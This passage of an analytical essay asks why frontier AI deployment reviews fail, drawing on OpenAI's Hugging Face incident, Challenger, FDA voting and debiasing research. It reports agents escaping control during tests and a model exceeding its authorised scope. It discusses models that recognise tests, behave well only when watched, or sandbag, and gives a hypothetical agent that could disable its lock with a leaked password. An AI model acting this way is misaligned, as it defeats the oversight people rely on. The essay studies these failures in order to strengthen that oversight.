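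OpenAI also hadn't run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Not For Private Gain quotes an employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Vaughan's theory would predict this, although one remark is weak evidence of what staff had come to accept.

The clearest evidence about incentives comes from a New York Times investigation, reprinted in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new protections followed.

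If that summary is complete, the executives responded to a question about safety by citing a deadline, without disputing the risk, and training in probability would not have changed their answer. But the newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, did not publish the full exchange, and the executives may have had other reasons. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

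These accounts establish that some engineers, incident responders and executives had warnings, but not that the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee did. The committee later oversaw the investigation, according to an OpenAI statement in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

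That gap matters because the committee seems able to slow the company down. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that management had not resisted. But its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. All but Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee. A committee like this can stop a test only if an employee or executive tells it what is going wrong.

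### Who holds the evidence now

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. According to Constantin's updated article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), it is undisputed that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

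Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all of a model's risks together. That could matter for a model whose hacking skills make its knowledge of biology more dangerous. But specialists may produce better evidence within their own subjects, and Jain can combine it. Incentives would depend most on whether those specialists also answer to managers with a launch date to meet, and OpenAI has not made that clear.

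### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.

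Better monitoring or judgement can help people who miss a warning, but people who ignore one need a reason to care or a colleague who can overrule them. Bonta's broader argument about culture implies that OpenAI mostly ignored the signs, but no court has ruled on this allegation (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported incidents, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes. But competing companies have similar reasons to hurry, so a failure they share could still come from incentives.

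California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 1,000 violations would cost each of the two named defendants $2.5 million. That amount is unlikely to affect a launch date, but losing the profits from a model might.

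### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that AI companies do not always launch. Internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's own researchers had also voiced concerns, and the company then dropped a public release planned for October. In this case, people inside the company found a problem, told someone with authority, and got the release stopped.

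By then, though, a false approval would have done OpenAI much more harm, so *F* in the formula above had risen. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got past new safeguards. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California had opened a formal investigation in the same month. Even an executive who cared only about the company would have held back models that he might have released a year earlier. Better reasoning, better incentives, or both could therefore explain the decision.

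OpenAI has not explained who made the decision or whether anyone argued for a launch. If the executives already wanted to hold the model, we can't tell from this case whether a worried researcher could have stopped a launch they wanted.

### Demands for a power to stop

Critics who think authority is the problem want to give someone a power that executives can't overrule. At OpenAI, the most direct change would be to make the Safety Advisory Group's "no" binding on leadership. The proposal mentioned earlier, to give the board and technical staff vetoes over training runs, has the same purpose.

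*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks every AI developer to name the person who can stop a system, not just recommend a stop or request a delay. It also asks for the date the arrangement takes effect, numbers that outsiders can check, and proof that someone has used or tested the power to stop. It asks companies that have never stopped anything to say so.

They would also have the company write a record before each important decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would also name any executive who overrode a warning. An outside supervisor would see the whole record, but the public version would leave out the challengers' names so that a junior employee could object without risking her career. Challengers' pay and promotion would not depend on whether the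 launch went ahead.

The record would cover releases and also earlier choices about what to test and which incidents to call minor, because those choices can settle a release months in advance. This rule would have applied to the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's tests continue. If something later went wrong, investigators would ask whether the decision maker had disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing. A reasonable decision would be defensible even if it turned out badly.

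Rosenbacke and colleagues base these proposals on theory and on 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They did not test whether named deciders make fewer false approvals. They also cite rocket launches, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch. A similar safeguard failed in 1986. Thiokol had something close to that power, since a NASA manager had said he wouldn't launch against its advice, but Thiokol's own managers reversed its initial advice not to launch.

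### Replies to the demands

A person with a veto can be biased too. Suppose a safety officer takes the blame for every disaster but never for a delay, so that a false approval is 990 times as bad for her as a needless hold. She would stop anything more than about 0.1% likely to be unsafe, whereas the public's limit in the earlier example was 1%. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this danger and compare it to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a more informative measure of a company than how often it stops.

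Whether an override does harm depends on which holds the executives reverse. In the earlier example, Panel A stopped 60% of unsafe deployments and 10% of safe ones, for a d-prime of 1.53. If executives reversed half of its holds at random, the figures would fall to 30% and 5%, and d-prime to 1.12. If they instead reversed a tenth of the holds on unsafe deployments and half of those on safe ones, the figures would be 54% and 5%, and d-prime would rise to 1.75. Overrides could therefore improve the panel's decisions if executives know something it doesn't, but would make them worse if executives reverse holds only because they dislike delay.

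Defenders of a final decider also argue that somebody has to weigh the dangers of a launch against its benefits and answer for the result. If ten people can each block a release, nobody is responsible for a needless hold, and each may relax because nine others are checking. This is a good argument against giving many people a veto, but a weaker one against the arrangement Rosenbacke and colleagues want, in which one named executive approves launches and one independent person can stop them.

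A less drastic option is to keep the override but make it visible. The senior NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead for Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. They could have stopped the launch, so a rule that sent every objection to them might have saved the crew without giving anyone else a veto.

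Aducanumab is a more sobering example, because the committee's votes were public and the FDA overruled them anyway. Visibility did have an effect later. The resignations and public argument made doctors wary, Medicare limited its coverage in 2022 to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Such a delayed response offers some protection against a drug that doctors prescribe one patient at a time, but little against a model that could cause a catastrophe within days of release.

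Written rules also constrain people less when those same people can delay finishing the rules. OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity before updating its framework to specify safeguards for that level. It paused some of the work and added protections, but Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising them "at the moment of need".

A workable compromise would let the chief executive overrule a review body only by signing a written explanation and sending it to the board, say, 72 hours before launch. The board would have time to act, and the executive would have to explain in his own words the deadline or the disagreement about evidence behind the decision. This would still depend on directors willing to oppose him.

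### Separating poor reasoning from poor incentives

To choose between these remedies, a company needs to know why it made bad approvals, and the reviewers' private estimates of the risk would help most. If the reviewers who approved an unsafe model each put the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, they had poor evidence or reasoned badly, and scoring or an outside expert might have helped. If they put it at 10% and approved the model anyway, they needed different incentives or someone who could stop them.

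Pressure can also lower the risk estimates themselves, because people find it easier to believe what suits them. A company could check for this by giving old files to equally qualified reviewers with no stake in the launch. Suppose its own panel stopped four of ten flawed releases and one of ten sound ones. If the other reviewers stop eight flawed releases and one sound one, the panel's stake in the launch is a likely cause of the difference. If they stop eight flawed releases and five sound ones, they may just be more cautious. If their results match the panel's, the problem is probably in the files or in how people read them.

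The timing of decisions and the reasons for reversals would provide further evidence of whether authority and incentives affect reviews. A company could compare decisions made in the week before an announced launch with decisions that had no deadline. When a panel moves from a hold to an approval, an auditor could ask what new evidence it had received. Thiokol's managers, for example, had no new test results when they changed their minds about launching Challenger.

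The most useful document on the Hugging Face attack would be what OpenAI's staff wrote on 27 June, when they advised that the tests didn't have to be stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning. If they wrote that the agents couldn't do any damage, they misjudged the danger, and a critic or a score sheet might have corrected them. But if their reason was that stopping would delay the launch, OpenAI needed someone with the power to stop the tests anyway.

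## Whether the gains survive in working organisations

A company whose reviewers misjudge dangers needs a remedy that works outside the laboratory. People in experiments usually have one short problem, enough time and nothing at stake. Reviewers at an AI company may have several hundred pages to read, a launch date next week and the head of research in the room. They may forget what they learned in a course, skip tedious steps, or fill in a form after making up their minds.

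Business schools, hospitals, intelligence agencies, drug regulators and transport planners have tried procedures meant to prevent predictable errors. The most useful studies measure the outcomes of decisions, such as whether a patient lived, but many measure only earlier results, such as test scores or estimates.

### Training people to resist bias

The easiest remedy is to train reviewers once, without changing their meetings. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), funded by a research agency of the American intelligence services, tested two kinds of training. The researchers randomly assigned adults in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and how to counter them, but only the game led players to make the errors, told them how biased their answers had been, and gave them more practice.

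In the first experiment, 243 people completed training on confirmation bias and two other biases. In the second, 238 people completed training on anchoring bias and two others. The table shows how far their overall bias scores fell.

| Training | Immediately | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
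| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Right after training in the first experiment, people who had watched the video recognised biases better than those who had played the game, scoring 69 out of 100 on average against 59. But the players committed fewer biases. Recognising a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, so a slide show about biases is probably a poor use of a review body's time.

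Neither experiment had an untrained group, so part of the fall in scores may have come from taking similar tests again. The participants also knew they were being tested. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) looked for an effect when people did not know this. They offered the first game to graduate business students in Paris. Separately, the students' teachers gave them an unannounced case in class.

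In a case modelled on the decision to launch the Challenger space shuttle, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another, on a different scale, showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. A student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the 108 students who had not yet played the debiasing game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played it.

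Trained students were about 13 percentage points less likely to make the worse choice, a relative reduction of 19%. The accepted manuscript gives the relative reduction as 29%, but the abstract of the journal version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, correctly gives 19%.

Students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Twenty-two of the untrained students had signed up but never came. To reduce this problem, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after. In that group, 48% of trained students raced, compared with 73% of untrained students.

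A more serious limitation for deployment review is that the right answer was always to withdraw. If the game had only made students more cautious, they would still have appeared to reason better. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result, but a student can be cautious about racing and confident that caution is right. A second case, in which the engine was safe, would have shown whether training helped students tell safe engines from unsafe ones. Even after training, most of the students entered the race.

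Reviews of this research are less encouraging than the best experiments. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training. Most of the studies that used games reported lasting gains, but only one study had checked whether people applied the training in a different, realistic setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training helps much in real life.

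*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen trained student would do better than an untrained one about 57% of the time. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and it remained uncertain whether the lessons lasted beyond the classroom.

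In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review, members of the team write that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge through education". This conflicts with the results from Pittsburgh and Paris. The type of training may explain the difference, since the post also reports that games worked better than lectures and that students needed practice with immediate feedback. But the most favourable studies come from a team that helped create the game, so independent trials would be valuable.

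The best evidence for training comes from forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a four-year series of tournaments, sponsored by the American intelligence community, in which people estimated the chances of real political events. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would average about 0.18 or 0.19.

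That is a modest gain, but greater caution can't easily explain it, because the Brier score penalises overestimating a risk as well as underestimating it. The tournaments also used events that nobody had designed to trick the participants. However, the forecasters only had to estimate probabilities, not persuade anyone to act on them.

### Training doctors

Doctors make consequential judgements under time pressure, and medical schools have tried hard to teach them about bias. Most experiments on this teaching still use written cases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes a study in which final-year medical students worked through five cases that contained common traps. Students who had learned about biases did significantly better than a control group, although the researchers had not assigned students to the groups fully at random.

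A 2019 randomised trial by Eoin O'Sullivan and Susie Schofield had a less favourable result. They gave some doctors and medical students a short set of prompts to slow down and question their first diagnosis. All 76 participants then diagnosed cases designed to mislead them. Those with the prompts got 2.8 cases right on average, and those without got 3.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet doctors who tried the prompts in separate interviews thought they had become more careful and accurate. A review body that asks its members whether a new procedure helps could be misled in the same way.

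Teaching specific facts may work better than telling people to think carefully. In a 2020 experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, doctors practised telling apart diseases that look alike. Later, they were less likely to mistake a new case for a disease they had recently seen. They had learned which symptoms to check, so they didn't need to notice a bias in their own thinking.

Reviewers of the medical research describe it quite differently, partly because they are counting different things. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, refers to a variety of outcomes and calls the results mixed but tending to favour training. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* refers to accurate diagnosis and fewer medical errors, which matter more to patients, and describes the benefits of many current methods as "limited to non-existent".

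Many researchers have catalogued biases without trying to reduce them. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* cites a review of 77 studies of bias in nursing, only five of which tested a remedy.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies went further and changed how analysts work. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 American law required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from favouring their first explanation. It has eight steps:

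1. List every explanation that could be true.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well they fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
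6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine it.

The fifth step of ACH can produce odd results. Suppose four pieces of evidence fit explanation A very well and one counts strongly against it, so its ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Explanation B has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B above A, even though almost nothing supports B, because it compares only the negative ratings, which total −1 for B and −2 for A. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, suspect that this rule misapplies an idea from the philosophy of science. Although a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, a single report rarely disproves the claim that a country is building a nuclear weapon.

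Researchers tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigning half to learn and use the method. Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to: the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) or Dengo (45%). Besides these population shares, the analysts had 12 clues, such as the man's age and languages, and knew how common each characteristic was in every tribe.

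Combining the clues with the sizes of the tribes gives a 46% chance that the man was a Conda and a 31% chance that he was a Dengo. The Dengo are 1.5 times as numerous as the Conda, but the clues fit the Conda 2.25 times as well as the Dengo. The clues alone fit the tiny Acanda tribe slightly better than the Conda, so an analyst who reasoned perfectly about the clues but ignored the tribes' sizes could still choose the wrong tribe.

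The table combines results from that paper and from *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which reports the same experiment.

| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
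| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between clues' rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but it did not help them find the answer. The difference in average error was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage. Both groups did badly, since someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe a 25% chance would have had an average error of only 13.5 points.

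Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group also followed the method's fifth step, which requires relying solely on the negative ratings. Dhami and colleagues point out that a British defence handbook also departs from the method by telling analysts to add up scores for how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH as analysts use it than of ACH as Heuer designed it. That is probably the more useful test for an organisation deciding whether to adopt the method.

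Defenders of ACH could object that most participants were inexperienced, and that real intelligence problems rarely come with exact figures for every clue. Dhami and colleagues reply that the method should work better on a tidy puzzle than on incomplete or deceptive evidence. That is plausible, but a grid might help most when there is too much evidence to remember, and this experiment didn't test that. It shows that an official method can be standard for years before anyone properly tests whether it works.

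Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement without changing how the analysts thought. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities just enough to make them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The adjustment reduced the average error by 35%. When they also averaged the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts, the error fell by 61%, from 23 points to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people, so even a small review body could use averaging.

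### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and requires the team to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed. Everyone introduces themselves, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention anything that worries them. The checklist guards against forgetting and gives junior staff a chance to speak.

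Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested the surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to New Delhi, and reported in 2009 that deaths fell by almost half. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant change after 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, introduced checklists. In a Norwegian trial published in 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues had surgical specialties in two hospitals start using the checklist in random order.

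| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 7,688 | 215,711 | 4,475 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% | 1.6%, 1.0% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% | 19.9%, 11.5% |

The eight-hospital study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control hospitals, so part of the improvement may have come from other changes or from the extra attention. The Ontario study also compared results before and after, but it covered nearly every hospital that could supply the data, including those unenthusiastic about the project. It was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths, but not a fall of about 15%. The Norwegian trial had the best design. Complications clearly fell there, but the fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

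Differences in how hospitals introduced the checklist may explain much of the gap. The eight hospitals had local leaders who trained the teams, and researchers who recorded whether staff carried out the basic safety steps. In Ontario, the government made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist, and almost all of them reported near-perfect compliance. The surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The Ontario researchers also looked at only three months of operations after each hospital started using the checklist, and patients in Ontario had a lower risk of dying to begin with.

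The Ontario figures don't show whether Leape was right. If the checklist halves deaths whenever a team actually uses it, the observed fall of about 8% would mean that roughly one team in six was using it. The same fall would fit a checklist that everyone used and that did very little. To tell which was true, researchers would have had to watch operations instead of relying on hospitals' reports. An AI company with a signed form for every release would likewise be unable to tell from the forms whether its review procedure was ineffective or just not followed.

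### Simultaneous voting at the FDA

Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees generally voted one after another, so later voters knew how their colleagues had voted. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting. Members usually press a button, then see all the votes displayed by name and explain their own.

This example shows why voting order could matter. Suppose nine advisers each have a 70% chance of reaching the right answer alone, and their errors are independent. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn, and each follows their own judgement unless one side already leads by two votes, in which case they join that side. The majority is now right only about 84% of the time, but the committee looks much more certain, because it is unanimous in 58% of votes, compared with 4% when everybody votes at once.

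The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed the FDA committees' votes and found good evidence that members who voted in sequence followed earlier voters, which was the problem the FDA wanted to solve. A lopsided vote under the new system, such as the one on aducanumab, is therefore more informative than it would have been under the old one.

Nobody appears to have shown that the FDA's switch to simultaneous voting led to better advice, let alone better approvals. To show this, researchers would need to know which drugs deserved approval, and to separate the effect of the switch from the effects of other rules the FDA changed in the same period. Members still discuss the drug before they vote, so a persuasive or senior colleague can influence them. But simultaneous voting costs almost nothing and takes no training, so a review body doesn't need strong evidence to justify adopting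 it.

### Adjusting project costs

British transport planners have used Kahneman's outside view for two decades. In guidance for the Department for Transport in 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI told planners to raise early cost estimates according to how much similar projects had overrun. For a railway, planners had to add 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. For a road, the figures were 15% and 32%.

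One of the first projects to have its budget checked against the record of similar projects was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added about 25% for surprises, for a total of £320 million. Judging by similar projects, a budget of £357 million would have had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. The city never built the full line, so nobody learned which figure was closest. The tramway it opened in 2014 joined much of that line to part of another and cost about £776 million against a budget of £545 million, so knowing about past overruns evidently didn't prevent another.

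Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method more systematically in 2016, using 56 completed projects, mostly in construction. Forecasts based on similar past projects were more accurate on average than those from two standard project-management methods, and they were most accurate when the past projects closely resembled the new one. This is good evidence that the method improves estimates, but it doesn't show that the improved estimates led to better decisions.

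Fewer overruns would not show that either. Suppose a railway estimated at £100 million ends up costing £145 million. If the government had added 40% to the estimate at the start, the overrun would have been £5 million instead of £45 million, but taxpayers would have paid the same. They benefit only if the higher estimate leads the government to cancel, shrink or redesign a project that isn't worth the money. Managers might even spend more because they have a larger budget.

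Adding the same percentage to every railway estimate corrects a bias the estimates share, which helps a government choose between a railway and a road or decide whether to build at all. It can't help the government rank one railway above another, because that requires knowing how the projects differ.

### A survey of 1,048 business decisions

Lovallo and Sibony's 2010 survey, published in McKinsey Quarterly, is the most ambitious attempt to connect procedures with results in ordinary companies. Managers reported which of 17 practices they had used in 1,048 major decisions, such as acquisitions and new products, and how well each decision had turned out. Eight practices concerned the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine concerned the process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior person's.

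The quality of the process explained about six times as much of the variation in results as the quality of the analysis, after controlling for industry, region and company size. Companies in the top quarter for process had a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter. The gap for analysis was 5.3 points, so good analysis was much more valuable than the "six times" figure suggests. Lovallo and Sibony noted that decisions with a very good process almost never rested on very poor analysis, because open discussion tends to expose it.

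The main weakness is that the managers described the process after they knew the result. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, students rated the same medical decision more highly when the patient survived, and managers may similarly remember a successful acquisition as the product of an open debate. A small effect on memory could produce a large difference in apparent success rates. Suppose that process makes no difference and half of all decisions succeed. If managers remember a good process in 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures, decisions remembered as having a good process will appear to succeed 60% of the time, and the others 40%.

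Good management may also lead to both more open debate and better investments, without one causing the other. The survey therefore gives companies a reason to test these practices, but it is weak evidence of how much they help. A company could get better evidence by recording how it makes each decision at the time, then comparing those records with the results a few years later.

### Why some procedures work better

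The table also covers the procedures from earlier sections. The last column rates how close the evidence comes to the outcome of a real decision, whatever the result was.

| Procedure | Nearest evidence | Result | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | Patients' deaths and complications | Large gains in some hospitals, no clear gain across Ontario | High |
| Structured interviews | Later job performance | Predicted it better than unstructured interviews | High |
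| Forecasting training | Real political events | 6% to 11% more accurate | Fairly high |
| Reference-class adjustment | Final costs of completed projects | More accurate forecasts, effect on decisions unclear | Fairly high |
| Mixed membership | Performance of existing teams | Very small positive correlation | Medium |
| Simultaneous voting | Votes of FDA advisers | Removes the chance to copy earlier votes, effect on approvals unknown | Medium |
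| Good process in general | Managers' own reports of results | Large gains, probably exaggerated | Medium |
| Premortem | Army cadets' field exercises | Better plans and fewer errors | Medium |
| Bias-training game | Unannounced classroom case | Fewer poor choices, perhaps from caution | Low |
| Bias training for doctors | Mostly written cases | Mixed | Low |
| Devil's advocate | Business exercises | Better recommendations than consensus | Low |
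| ACH | Puzzle with a calculated answer | No gain in accuracy | Low |

The more successful procedures tend to make people do something specific at the moment it matters. A surgical team checks the antibiotics before the first cut, and a planner looks up past overruns before setting a budget. The doctors who learned to tell similar diseases apart knew which symptoms to look for. General advice to slow down and consider other possibilities has done less well, perhaps because people making a mistake usually think they have already considered them. Training seems to work best when people make errors, see them corrected and try again.

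A specific procedure can still fail if its rule is bad. ACH specifies the steps, but it makes analysts discard supporting evidence and gives them no way to use the sizes of the tribes, so following it more faithfully might not have helped. The Ontario checklist had sensible rules, but surgical teams may not have followed them. A company whose new procedure disappoints should find out whether the rules are bad or staff aren't following them before it adds more training or more steps.

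Research quality also explains some of the pattern. Several of the largest gains come from studies without a control group or from people reporting on their own decisions, while the randomised tests of ACH and of the doctors' prompts found no gain. The Norwegian checklist trial, however, was randomised and found a large fall in complications. It also had thousands of similar cases whose results became known within weeks, which most deployment reviews lack.

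## Whether the evidence carries over to frontier AI

People who doubt that evidence from other fields applies to AI usually start with how long it takes to see whether a procedure works. A hospital can count its patients' complications a month after adopting a checklist, but an AI company that adopts a new review procedure may wait years for one severe incident, and by then it will be selling different models.

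Research on how people behave in meetings should carry over fairly well, because people who review AI models also meet to make decisions. The FDA's advisers copied earlier votes, and nothing about language models would stop the people reviewing them from doing the same. Research on accuracy is harder to transfer. It studied interviewers and forecasters whose evidence was roughly what it seemed to be and whose judgments were later checked against outcomes, which may not be true of AI review.

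### What is different about AI review

People who review frontier AI deployments have few similar past cases to draw on. For example, a panel that has reviewed five chatbots has little to compare with the first model that can run a laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk-management standards for AI were written when systems did one narrow job, and that the field has changed too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to replace them.

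Feedback on rare harms is almost absent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a risk that is unacceptable if a system has at least a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. To be 95% sure from experience alone that the risk is below that limit, a company would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. Even a limit of 1 in 100 per year would take 300 years to confirm.

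Frontier AI reviewers also have little time. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and expected its argument to cover only the model's immediate successors, within four months. A three-month review would use up most of that period.

The developer also produces most of the evidence, as drug companies do when they run their own trials. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. It could also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities.

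### When the evidence misleads everyone

Suppose that 40% of unsafe models recognise the safety tests and behave well in them. Their files look just like the files of safe models, so a panel that relies on the files will stop them only as often as it stops safe ones. If the panel stops 10% of safe models and catches every other unsafe model, the share of unsafe models it stops is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 10% = 64%

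A score sheet or devil's advocate can't raise that figure unless the panel gets other evidence or also stops more safe models. Adding members, even outsiders, doesn't help if they read the same file. The reviewers' separate estimates may agree closely, but this is less reassuring than usual because they all rely on the same evidence.

A procedure can help if it changes the evidence. A critic might ask what the file would look like if the model were hiding something, and the panel might then order a different kind of test, such as studying the model's behaviour during ordinary work inside the company. If that test exposed half of the models that had fooled the first tests, the panel could stop up to 82% of unsafe models. The 40% figure is invented, but the limit exists whatever the true figure is. This limit makes the power to demand new tests more valuable in AI review than in fields where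 the evidence can't adapt to the test.

### How a safety case works

In a safety case, a developer writes down why its evidence supports its conclusion, so that reviewers can find assumptions such as "the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it". British nuclear regulators formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI now treats safety cases as a model for the documents it wants before large training runs.

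Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states how safe the system must be, the argument explains why it meets that standard, the evidence supports the argument, and the scope states when the argument holds. The developer writes the case, and a reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision makers. Everyone assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. On the night before the Challenger launch, this burden of proof was reversed, and Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

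The software agent from the earlier example can illustrate one branch of such an argument:

- **Claim:** The lock keeps the agent inside each customer's own systems.
- **Evidence:** In 400 trials with the lock on, the agent never reached an outside server.
- **Assumption:** The trial network resembles the customers' networks.

A reviewer could challenge the evidence because zero escapes in 400 trials is compatible with an escape rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean up to about 75 escapes a month at 10,000 tasks a month. She could also challenge the assumption. The trial network had no exposed administrator's password, but a hospital technician might leave one in a file, and the agent could use it to switch off the lock.

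Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The developer could answer it by repeating the trials with passwords left in files, or could narrow the claim to customers whose networks it has inspected. If some doubt remains, the decision makers should know how large the risk is and explicitly accept it.

Reviewers using a score sheet would probably have rated the 400 trials highly. The safety case shows that this rating depends on an assumption about passwords. It is much less certain that exposing such assumptions leads to better decisions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Doctors who used prompts to question their first diagnosis also thought the prompts had helped.

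### An external review of DeepMind's safety case

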